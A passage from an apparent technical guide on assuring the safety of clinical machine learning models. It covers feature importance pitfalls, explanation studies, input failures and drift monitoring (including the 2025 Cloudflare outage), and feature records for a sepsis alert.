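If a developer shuffles X₁, each prediction is wrong by half the difference between that case's reading and another's. The difference between two unrelated readings has variance 2, so the squared error rises by ¼ × 2 = 0.5. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove more generally that when each input contributes a separate term to the prediction, an input's permutation importance is twice the variance of its term.

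| Test | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffle one input | 0.5 |
| Shuffle both together, keeping each pair of readings intact | 2 |
| Delete one input and refit | 0 |
| Delete both inputs and refit | 1 |

A fault in the sensor for the deleted input would immediately make the predictions worse, but a reviewer who sees only the zero might conclude that the model ignores that input. A reviewer might also add the 0.5 for each input and expect a rise of 1 if both sensors failed, when the true rise would be 2.

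Deleting both inputs and refitting the model reduces accuracy less than shuffling both, because a refitted model with no inputs predicts the average, while the original model still uses the wrong readings. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) reports a similar pattern on real data. Removing or shuffling a single input gave almost the same accuracy, but shuffling three or more reduced accuracy clearly more than removing them. Shuffling is therefore better for estimating the effect of a failure in operation, while refitting without an input is better for deciding whether to collect it.

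The results also depend on which model training happened to produce, even among models with the same inputs and test score. A model that uses only X₁ is equally accurate here, but shuffling X₁ raises its error by 2 and shuffling X₂ has no effect. The model 3X₁ − 2X₂ also predicts perfectly, but shuffling X₁ raises its error by 18.

Shapley values also depend on how the software calculates v(S), because it has to fill in the inputs that are not in S. Consider the model that uses only X₁, and suppose both sensors read 2, against an average of 0. If the software draws the missing inputs from the whole dataset, X₁ gets a value of 2 and X₂ gets 0, which correctly describes the model. If it draws only values consistent with the known inputs, each sensor gets 1, even though the model ignores X₂. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the two definitions can differ by an arbitrary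 factor when inputs are perfectly correlated. A Shapley value in a safety document therefore means little unless the document also states how the software filled in the missing inputs.

### Correlated inputs

Few real inputs are identical, but many are correlated, and this can change how they rank by importance. Suppose two inputs each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target and a correlation of c with each other. With all variables scaled to a variance of 1, Gregorutti and colleagues' formula for normally distributed data gives each a permutation importance of 2 × (0.6 / (1 + c))². This is 0.72 when the inputs are uncorrelated and 0.20 when c is 0.9. A third, independent input whose correlation with the target is 0.4 has an importance of 0.32. It therefore ranks last when the other two are uncorrelated and first when c is 0.9, although its own correlation with the target is the same in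 both cases.

Shuffling correlated inputs also creates impossible cases, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic. The model has never trained on such patients, so its errors on them may be a poor guide to its errors on real ones. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found in simulations that shuffling correlated inputs made importance scores very misleading for flexible models such as random forests and neural networks, but not for linear models.

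Shuffling an input to measure its importance can mislead even when the model is linear. Ewald and colleagues simulated data with two nearly identical inputs that had nothing to do with the target. Their linear model, which also included interactions between inputs, contained the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which normally cancel out. Shuffling either input stopped them from cancelling, so both inputs appeared to matter. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that this kind of false importance persists however large the test set is, and proposes shuffling an input in a way that preserves its relationship with the other inputs.

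The importance of x₁ is misleading for a scientist who wants to know what predicts the target, but a safety engineer should take it seriously. If the sensor for x₁ drifts upwards by 10 units, the prediction moves by 3.6. Conditional shuffling, which would correct the misleading importance, would also hide this weakness.

### The York ventilator study

Patients who cannot breathe unaided need a ventilator, connected through a tube in the windpipe. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 25 inputs from the MIMIC-III intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would be ready for removal of the tube within the next hour. The network's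 AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. They chose the network for its accuracy and used explanation methods to make up for its opacity.

DeepLIFT ranked the inputs by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference case and tracing the difference back to the inputs. The reference case had the lowest value of every input in the data. Averaged over all patients, the most important inputs were the sedation score, the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Clinicians found the ranking reasonable, and it agreed with a published checklist for weaning patients from ventilators.

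The clinicians could conclude that the network mostly used information they would use themselves, but not that it used this information correctly. They also could not rule out an effect of age in some small group of patients, since an average over all patients can hide it.

The network could also have produced this ranking by learning to recognise when staff were preparing to remove the tube. Staff choose the ventilator mode, the oxygen fraction and one of the two pressures, and they adjust these settings as they prepare. Such a network would still have a high AUC, but its predictions would mostly reflect decisions doctors had already made, as happened with antibiotic orders in Epic's original sepsis model. Jia and colleagues mention that clinicians control the ventilator mode, but did not test this explanation. Retraining without the settings would show how much of the accuracy depends on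 them.

The team also generated counterfactual examples for one patient, a 78-year-old woman. A score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue.

| | Actual patient | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in supplied air | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Pressure setting (PEEP) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trial of unaided breathing | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
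| Number of inputs changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Jia and colleagues treated the need to change at least five inputs as evidence that the prediction was robust for this patient, and said that a claim about the whole model would require many more examples. The evidence is weak even for her, because the DiCE software searches for a few varied examples and does not prove that changing one or two inputs would leave the prediction unchanged.

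Versions 1 and 3 should also worry a clinician, because the patient is still on pure oxygen in both. Doctors normally want a patient to manage on much less oxygen before they remove the tube. Few patients on pure oxygen would complete a breathing trial, so the network may be responding to a combination that was not in its training data. Either way, the counterfactuals are more useful for raising questions about the model than for showing that it is robust.

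In their safety argument, the team used the ranking to support a claim of valid clinical association and the counterfactuals to support a claim of robustness. They left parts of the argument incomplete and said the evidence was not enough to justify using the model on patients. They also noted that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanation methods.

### The watermark experiment

Attribution methods score the importance of each pixel. In a well-known 2019 study, one such method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and many researchers took this as proof that these methods reveal shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a watermark is highlighted because the model has learned to use it or only because it is conspicuous.

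The experiment used three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. Twenty-five networks were trained on each version and tested on all three. The table shows average AUCs.

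| Training images | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the first row had learned the shortcut. If attributions reflect what a model has learned, they should assign much more importance to the watermark in those networks than in the others. Clark and colleagues checked this with five popular attribution methods. When a test image had a watermark, the pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, whichever dataset the network had trained on. Without the watermark, the same area received about average importance.

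The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the watermark area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The area's importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks. The attribution maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network.

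The researchers then reversed how the images stored brightness, so that bright pixels had low numbers instead of high ones. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than before instead of more, and a third did so for two of the three training sets. The formula for one of these methods, Integrated Gradients, helps explain this. It multiplies a measure of the model's sensitivity to a pixel by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline. If the baseline is zero, a pixel stored as zero gets no importance, however much the model uses it.

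A second experiment varied the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods again followed the brightness of the test image, whether or not brightness had been informative in training.

The study covers only one type of network, photographs and default settings, so it does not show that attributions fail equally badly on tables of patient data. Using an uninformative watermark can also help a network, because recognising the mark helps it to discount how the mark changes the appearance of the animal underneath. That could justify giving the watermark some importance in the networks trained on the balanced images, but not the even higher importance it received in networks trained without watermarks. The five methods tested did not include DeepLIFT, but the York ranking also depends on a chosen reference case.

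Ordinary accuracy tests on altered data detected the shortcut. When the watermark stopped being informative, AUC fell by 0.13 for the networks that had learned the shortcut and did not fall for those trained on balanced images. Editing a suspected cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with X-ray markers, gives similarly direct evidence of what a model uses.

### Repeatability and effects on users

Explanations of tabular models can also change when the model and the case stay the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same predictions with different random samples of background data. In one example, a model confidently classified a loan applicant as a bad risk. One run attributed this mainly to the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and another to savings, current account and credit history. The researchers found such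 instability across four datasets and several types of model, even for confident predictions. One way of choosing the background data made the explanations more repeatable but could move them far from those obtained with the full dataset, so an explanation can be repeatable and still be poor.

Researchers can measure accuracy more directly by making an edit whose effect they know. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP this way on 100 pairs of texts, using features extracted from inside a language model. SHAP ranked the affected features above the others fairly well when an edit inserted something (AUC 0.79), but hardly better than chance when an edit removed something (AUC 0.52). If this weakness extends to other models, SHAP would be a poor way to discover that missing information had changed a prediction.

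Explanations can also influence the people who judge them. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. They compared decisions made with eight versions of Shapley values to decisions made without an explanation. None of the versions made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations made them more confident. The reviewers were judging single cases, not the safety of a model, so the result applies only indirectly to clinicians who approve a ranking of inputs. It is still a reason to ask clinicians which inputs they expect to matter before showing them the ranking.

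### Explanations in NHS safety documents

Two clinical safety standards govern health software in England's NHS: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use their products. Neither specifies what evidence an AI developer should give about how a model reaches its predictions. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five points.

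| Stage | Evidence | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Importance of inputs across all patients | Hazard Log |
| Validation | Explanations of single cases, counterfactuals | Clinical Risk Management File |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' review of the explanations | Clinical Evaluation Report |
| Release | Summary of findings and remaining risks | Clinical Safety Case |
| Use | Changes in importance over time | Surveillance reports |

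The proposal illustrates this with a sepsis warning system. SHAP shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white-cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate, and the developers record this as a hazard. They add data, retrain the model and run SHAP again. The weights now look better balanced, and the developers include this result as evidence in the safety case.

This example is simulated, and the paper gives no error rates for it. The example shows which document each result would go into, but not whether SHAP would find a real fault or whether the retrained model would miss fewer patients. Lactate might have had a low score only because a correlated input, such as blood acidity, carried the same information. A more even distribution of Shapley values is not a safety requirement, and a model could have one and still miss more cases of sepsis.

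Gigiu calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive", recommends reporting how stable they are, and says that nobody has yet tested the framework in a live NHS setting. But it also describes explanations as core safety evidence, which is hard to justify on the evidence so far.

The proposal is more convincing for the Hazard Log than for the safety case. An unreliable explanation may harm patients if it leads someone to close a real hazard, while recording a hazard that does not exist leads to an unnecessary investigation. An attribution should therefore be enough to open an entry in the log, but closing one should require a measured change in the model's errors.

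*Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the UK medicines regulator (MHRA) that is not formal policy, records similar doubts about the reliability of SHAP and related methods. Participants suggested comparing several methods, since agreement might indicate reliability. Agreement does not guarantee it, however, because in the watermark experiment all five methods highlighted the watermark in networks that had not learned to use it as a clue. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving doctors a card with each SHAP plot to help them judge which of the plot's obvious readings are justified. Such a card could prevent some misreadings but would not make the SHAP values more reliable.

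### Combining tests to support a claim

The right combination of tests depends on what the safety case claims about the input.

| Claim | Tests that can support it |
|---|---|
| A fault in this input would do little harm | Shuffle it alone, then together with any inputs that could fail at the same time, and try realistic faults |
| The model could do without this input | Delete it, retrain several times, and compare errors at each site and in each group of patients |
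| The model does not rely on this proxy | Test cases in which the proxy and the outcome disagree, change only the proxy, and retrain without it |
| The model uses this input where the hazard requires it | Change only this input for the patients concerned and count the decisions that change |

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a test of disagreeing cases for text classifiers that would also work on tabular data. To test the nursing-home input, developers would compare false alarm rates among patients without sepsis. Suppose the rate is 24% for those admitted from nursing homes and 12% for the rest. The difference might be due to the input, or to the residents' greater age and frailty. The developers can then change only the place of admission in the residents' records. If the false alarm rate falls from 24% to 22%, the input itself accounts for little of the difference. The model could still be inferring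 the place of admission from other inputs, so the developers would also need to test it on data in which the link between nursing homes and sepsis is weaker.

Retraining without a proxy cannot replace that last test, because it can understate how much the original model relies on the proxy. In the earlier nursing-home example, a change in the homes' referral policy would make the original model miss 15 more cases per 100 septic patients, while retraining without the input added only five.

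Average scores are also unsuitable for inputs that protect a small group of patients. The steroid column, for example, barely affects overall accuracy. To check whether the model uses it, developers should take the records of septic patients who have no fever because of steroids, change the steroid entry to "no", and count how many alerts disappear. If none do, the model is not using an input that the hazard analysis required.

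Developers have to repeat these tests after every retraining, because the new model may rely on the same inputs differently even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Attribution methods can help developers choose which inputs to test first, particularly when there are too many to test one by one.

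## Handling missing, corrupted and changing inputs in operation

A model that passed every test before release can still fail in service because an input stops arriving or contains errors. Inputs come from sources such as laboratories, sensors and other teams' databases, and whoever runs a source can change it without knowing that a model depends on it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), argue from experience at Google that dependencies on data create more maintenance work than dependencies on code. Standard tools can list the code a program relies on, but few can trace the data it uses.

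Even correcting an input can make a model less reliable. Suppose a hospital's lactate analyser has read 0.3 mmol/L too high for years, and a sepsis model has learned to treat readings above 2.3 as a warning. If a technician then fixes the calibration, a patient whose true level is 2.2 will show 2.2 instead of 2.5, and the model will no longer treat the result as a warning.

An input that adds little accuracy can still make a model fail if it changes or disappears. In another example from Sculley and colleagues, a company changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and new ones in a model. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on the products for which it still relied on them. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing the model without each input in turn and removing those that do not help. A spare sensor would fail this test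 because it duplicates another input, which is another reason to keep it outside the model.

### How inputs fail in service

| Failure | Example in a sepsis alert | Check that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The link to the laboratory goes down | Number of results received per hour |
| Stale | The system keeps copying yesterday's lactate forward | Age of each value |
| Duplicated | One blood test arrives twice and counts as two | Row counts, a unique identifier for each result |
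| Changed unit or definition | Lactate arrives in mg/dL instead of mmol/L | Range and distribution checks, notice from the laboratory |
| Computed differently in training and in service | Mean temperature covers 24 hours in training but starts at midnight in service | Both calculations on the same patient |

The last failure is called *training/serving skew*. It often arises because developers write flexible code to prepare old records and engineers write separate, faster code for the live system. At 2 am, the live mean in the example covers two hours of readings instead of 24, so it misses a fever from the previous evening. Neither the two-hour mean nor the 24-hour mean looks odd by itself, so the fault is visible only when the two are compared.

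Few of these failures have much to do with machine learning. Slides from a 2021 conference, published by the computing association USENIX, cite an analysis of 15 years of outages and list the usual causes as badly validated rollouts, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attack. One of its products, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person, and website owners can block traffic based on the score. Cloudflare lists the model's features in a file that it rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a faulty version of this file caused the company's worst outage since 2019, according to its report published the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

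The query used to build the file retrieved the name and type of every column in the features table from a database system. It did not specify a database, which had never mattered because the account running it could see only one, called "default". At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see "r0", which holds the underlying tables. The query then returned columns from both databases, so the file contained many duplicate features.

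The model used about 60 features, and the software that handles traffic had reserved memory for at most 200, a limit the faulty file exceeded. The published figures do not fully explain how, since doubling 60 gives only 120. Either the query returned several copies of each column or the file normally had more rows than the model used.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
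| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors (elsewhere the report gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two affected services fall back to an older version of the proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers concentrate on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network and most traffic recovers |
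| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The automated test took three minutes to detect the errors, but engineers needed nearly three hours to stop the faulty files. One reason was that the network kept recovering and failing again. The permissions change had reached only part of the database cluster, so the file generated every five minutes could be good or bad. The team first suspected an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside the network, describes the same pattern of recovery and failure.

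Cloudflare was moving its customers between two versions of its proxy, the software that every request passes through. The new version crashed and visitors saw error pages, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those who did not use it noticed nothing.

For a website, the silent failure probably did less harm, and Cloudflare itself fell back to the older proxy at 13:05. In a hospital, a silent failure may do more harm than a crash. If a sepsis model crashes, the nurses can see that it has stopped, but if it gives every patient a risk score of zero, they can't distinguish the failure from a ward without sepsis. A model that cannot compute a score should therefore return an explicit "no score", never a number that could be a real result.

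The software did detect that the file exceeded the limit of 200, but the programmers had assumed this would never happen and had not written a safe response.

Some customers used their own fallback and sent visitors directly to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first of these switches at 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. Switching restored service but removed the bot filtering and slowed access for distant users. Network delay from Tokyo to the social network X rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds.

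A second outage, on 5 December 2025, hit 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. It also began with a configuration change that reached the whole network at once. Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. Most configuration changes now reach a small share of traffic first, and the system reverses them automatically if errors rise. If the software cannot read a new feature file, it keeps using the last good one, an approach Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no earlier file, it lets traffic through ("fail open").

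A gradual rollout would probably catch another crash quickly. It would catch a repeat of the zero scores only if the automatic checks also track the scores, because the old proxy produced no errors. Failing stale suits some data better than others. An hour-old feature list is nearly as good as a new one, but a patient's lactate reading from yesterday may be dangerously misleading.

### Google's checklist and what followed

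Much of current practice for checking inputs goes back to Sculley and colleagues and to a checklist from another group at Google. Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score* (2017), list 28 tests in four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. Several concern inputs directly:

- Write down what each feature should look like in a schema, and check live data against it. An adult's height, for instance, should be between one and ten feet.
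- Confirm that every feature adds enough to justify its cost.
- Test the code that computes the features.
- Subscribe to announcements from the teams that supply data, and make sure they know who uses it.
- Log a sample of live inputs and check that the training code computes identical values.
- Monitor the age of tables that other processes refresh.

A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The tests fall into four groups, and the team's overall score is its lowest group total, so a team with 6, 6, 5 and 1 scores 1. All tests carry equal weight, which encourages teams to start with any test but makes the score a poor measure of safety.

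Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no single test was used by more than 80% of them. They call the test for training/serving skew perhaps the most important and the least implemented. One team discovered that it was creating its features with a thousand-line file that had no tests. Several others relied on the larger service that supplied their data to detect problems, although that service might have different requirements. For example, a two-hour delay could be acceptable for a laboratory but not for a sepsis alert.

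Later work has found that such checks are necessary but not enough. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes models at Meta with tens of thousands of features, some of which are almost always broken. Most systems there checked data against a schema but still had many corrupted inputs. Engineers also received an alert whenever the share of cases with a value for some feature dropped by more than 30%, but they got so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method.

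Meta retrains its models often, which makes a broken input more harmful. If a bug in an app mutes the sound, models retrained that day learn from faulty audio features and get worse again once someone fixes the bug. A test on held-out data may not reveal this, because those data have the same fault. Shankar and colleagues developed a method called GATE that groups correlated features and compares each day's data with many earlier days, so that normal weekend changes do not trigger an alarm. On Instagram data, GATE's alarms were correct 2.1 times as often, on average, as those of an earlier method.

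GATE is designed to warn of faults that lower a model's overall performance, which is sensible for ranking posts. Safety-related models need stricter monitoring, because a system tuned this way could miss the loss of a sepsis model's steroid column. Inputs that the hazard analysis requires should have their own alarms, whatever their effect on overall performance.

*Automated data validation in machine learning systems*, a paper from Amazon, reports that many industrial systems do not make full use of data validation and cites the lack of automation as a main reason.

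### Checks and missing-value rules for each input

A schema check confirms that a value has the right type and format, and a range check confirms that it is possible. Suppose a sepsis alert accepts temperatures from 25 to 45°C and lactate from 0.2 to 30 mmol/L. If a new thermometer reports in Fahrenheit, a normal reading of 98.6 fails the range check. If the laboratory changes lactate to mg/dL, a healthy patient's 1.0 becomes 9.0, which passes, and the model receives a value typical of severe illness. A much narrower range would reject readings from the sickest patients, so detecting this fault requires a check across many patients, such as monitoring the median lactate, which would rise ninefold within hours.

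Developers also have to decide what the system does when a value is missing or fails a check. Replacing the value with the average makes a very ill patient look typical. Reusing the last value is reasonable for a limited time, which depends on how quickly the quantity changes. A recorded age can be reused for months, but a lactate result might be too old to use after six hours.

How a missing value should be handled also depends on why it is missing. The pneumonia model, for example, treated a zero for unmeasured blood urea nitrogen as a sign of lower risk. If the link to the laboratory failed and the system recorded zeros, the model would assign a lower risk to every patient whose result was missing. The live system should therefore distinguish tests that were not ordered from results that did not arrive, and pass only the first to the model as ordinary missing values.

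### Fallback models

A fallback model is a model trained without the failed input. Suppose a hospital's main model misses 20 of every 100 septic patients when all its inputs are available. If the laboratory system fails and the average lactate value replaces each patient's result, the main model misses 35, while a fallback model that never used lactate misses 26. If the safety requirement allows no more than 30, the hospital can keep the alert running during the failure only by switching to the fallback model.

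Fifteen inputs can fail in 32,767 combinations, too many to prepare for separately. But inputs from the same source tend to fail together. If the 15 come from the laboratory, the bedside monitors and the prescribing system, there are only seven combinations of failed sources. Six leave at least one source working, and each of these would need a fallback model. In the seventh, all three sources fail and the system gives no score. Each fallback model needs its own alert threshold and test results. The rule that switches between models can also fail, as with environment-adaptive selection.

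Cloudflare's choice to fail open has no direct equivalent in a hospital, because a silent alert misses patients and staff soon ignore one that sounds for everybody. When no model can run, the safest response is usually to display clearly that there is no score and return to the manual checks that nurses made before the alert existed. For this to work, nurses need to stay practised in those checks.

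### Fault-injection tests

Fault injection means deliberately breaking an input in a test copy of the system to see what happens. Testers should write down the expected result before the test.

| Fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| Remove all laboratory results | Switch to the fallback model within five minutes and tell the ward |
| Freeze lactate at its current value | Stop using each result after six hours |
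| Multiply lactate by nine | Raise an alarm within two hours, although each value is in range |
| Send every result twice | Discard the copies without changing any score |
| Supply a feature list with 10,000 rows | Reject it and keep the last good list |

Running the last test on both of Cloudflare's proxies would have exposed the crash and the zero scores before they affected customers. Testers should count the patients the model misses as well as the alarms. If a unit change takes two hours to trigger an alarm, testers should also report how many alerts the model got wrong in that time.

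The tests should also cover how staff respond and how the system is recovered. Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise rolling back to an earlier model under normal conditions, because rollback is an emergency procedure. Cloudflare held a drill for more than 200 staff in April 2026 because its own security systems had slowed engineers down during the outages.

Fault injection covers only the faults that someone thinks of, but testers need to anticipate only the faulty input, not its cause. Few people would have proposed a change in database permissions, but a list with too many rows has the same effect whether it comes from a permissions change, a bad query or a typing error.

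### Measuring input drift

Some changes are gradual and break no rule. To detect them, developers compare the current distribution of an input with its distribution in the training data. The most common measure in banking is the *population stability index* (PSI). It divides the input's values into groups and adds up, over all groups,

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of cases in group i in the training data and pᵢ is the share now. Suppose half of a hospital's patients were over 65 when developers trained the model, and 70% are now. The older group contributes 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.067 and the younger one −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102, for a total of about 0.17.

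*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 means a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 a minor one, and above 0.2 a significant one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) puts the threshold for a significant change at 0.25. The shift in the example counts as minor by either rule. These limits are conventions with little statistical basis, and the index also depends on the number of cases and groups.

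If the training data are much larger than the new sample, random variation alone gives an average population stability index (PSI) of about (k − 1)/n for k groups and n new cases. With ten groups and 50 new cases, that is 0.18, which is almost at the limit even though the input distribution hasn't changed. With 500 new cases, it is 0.018.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured the effect using census data with 14 inputs and a threshold of 0.2. Each simulated day's cases came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false.

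| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

Singh recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions without grouping the values, as a default for smaller batches. It gave a false alarm on at most 0.4 of 30 days, which is suspiciously low. Singh tested at the 5% level, which should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days for a single input and more for 14 inputs. The detailed results are also identical with and without a correction for multiple tests, although Singh describes a substantial reduction. The finding about PSI is easier to trust because the arithmetic supports it.

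A hospital with 60 new patients a day could calculate PSI weekly, on 420 cases, and avoid most false alarms. But it might then detect a change up to a week late, so it would still need the faster checks for sudden faults.

PSI also cannot show why an input changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. When a new lender runs credit checks on the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry, and the model rates many people as riskier although their risk has not changed. PSI would rise in the same way if customers had started to seek more credit.

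### Drift and accuracy

An input drift alarm detects changes in the inputs but doesn't measure the model's accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model has correctly learned that 10% of patients over 65 and 4% of younger patients develop sepsis.

| | Training data | More older patients | Older patients' risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients over 65 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| PSI | – | 0.17 | 0 |
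| Average predicted risk | 7% | 8.2% | 7% |
| Actual rate of sepsis | 7% | 8.2% | 12% |

The predictions in the third column are still right even though the input has drifted. In the last column, the model badly underestimates the risk although the input has not changed. PSI misses this because it measures only changes in P(X), and here P(Y | X) has changed. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes that not every shift in the data makes a model significantly worse, and proposes testing for changes in the model's error rather than in its inputs.

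PSI computed on one input at a time does not even detect every change in P(X). Suppose half of all patients have a fever and half have a fast heartbeat. If the two symptoms always occurred together before and now never do, both shares are still 50%, so both indices are zero.

A shift in P(X) alone can still lower accuracy, because models often perform poorly on rare cases, which can become common. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked fraud-detection models over four successive periods. Every model got steadily worse, although a test found no significant change in P(Y | X). The researchers attribute the decline to the shift in inputs, which is plausible, but the test result does not prove that P(Y | X) stayed the same.

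The direct solution is to measure accuracy in operation, but that requires knowing the outcomes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that accuracy monitoring is therefore better suited to periodic audits than to real-time use. A bank may wait 12 months to learn whether a borrower defaults. A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient had sepsis, so there is less reason to monitor a sepsis alert through input drift alone. Comparing the average predicted risk with the actual rate, as Sculley and colleagues suggest, would reveal the problem in the last column, where the predicted risk is 7% and the actual rate is 12%.

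*FMMO* (2026) combines drift detection with a performance estimate that uses the model's own confidence and needs no outcomes. It is designed for changes in the input distribution, P(X). In the last column of the table, the inputs are the same as before, so neither the model's confidence nor the estimate would change.

Automatically retraining after each drift alarm is not safe either. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that learn continuously from a stream of data. More correct alarms were associated with higher error in 12 of 29 configurations, and with lower error in only two. This is a correlation, possibly because a model that starts afresh at every alarm discards knowledge that was still useful. A drift alarm should prompt an investigation, first of the source and then of the model's errors.

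### Changes that reopen the safety assessment

Sculley and colleagues sum up the effect of altering a model's inputs as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If developers add blood acidity to a sepsis model and retrain it, the model may give less weight to lactate, and earlier tests of how it behaves when lactate is missing or wrong no longer apply. After a change, it is more practical to reopen the parts of the assessment that depend on the input than to repeat the whole assessment, as the principle taken literally would require. Under that rule, a model with 50 inputs, each of which changes once in two years, would need 25 complete reassessments a year, and developers would have a strong reason to put off useful corrections.

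| Change | Reopen the assessment? | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Add an input | Yes | Timestamp audit, new failure modes, all tests of the retrained model |
| Remove an input | Yes | Check whether any hazard requires it, then test the retrained model |
| Redefine an input or change its unit | Yes | Convert back to the old definition and verify, or retrain and test |
| Replace the equipment, with the same definition | Only if results differ enough to matter | Measure the same samples on both machines |
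| Change a range limit or missing-value rule | Yes, for hazards that involve the input | Repeat the fault-injection tests |
| Switch temporarily to a fallback model | No, if the assessment already covers it | Record the switch and its duration |

New inputs deserve the most work when they come from a new source. Teams told Breck and colleagues that adding new sources takes much more time and brings more risk than combining existing data in new ways. For example, a model that already uses heart rate and blood pressure can use their ratio without depending on a new supplier. Adding a feed from a wearable device would make the model depend on a manufacturer, a wireless link and ongoing software updates.

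When equipment is replaced, developers can decide in advance how large a difference in readings to accept, based on how it affects the model's decisions. Suppose the laboratory runs 200 patients' samples on the old and new lactate analysers, and the new one reads 0.1 mmol/L higher on average. The hospital might accept the analyser as it is if the model's alert changes for one patient, but if it changes for 12, someone has to correct the readings or reopen the assessment. The average difference alone is not enough to predict the number of changed alerts, which depends mostly on how many patients are close to the threshold.

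These rules work only if the developers hear about changes in time. A hospital could require the laboratory to give 30 days' notice before changing a test, but Cloudflare's engineers had no reason to think that a permissions change would affect a model. Automatic checks therefore have to cover unannounced changes. When such a change forces a hospital to drop an input at night, nobody can reassess the model before morning, so the developers must already have tested the fallback and limited how long it may run.

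## Recording the choice and meeting regulators' requirements

A *feature record* lists each input with its source, reason for use, known weaknesses and owner. Its main readers are people who took no part in choosing the inputs, such as maintenance engineers, hospital safety staff and outside reviewers. For example, when a laboratory announces a new lactate analyser, someone at the hospital has to find out which models use lactate, what each model assumes about the readings and which tests to repeat. The developers knew this when they chose the input, but some may have left since.

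### An entry for lactate

This invented entry is for the sepsis alert in the earlier examples.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition and unit | Most recent lactate concentration in blood, in mmol/L, from the central laboratory. Accepted range 0.2 to 30. Excludes bedside analysers |
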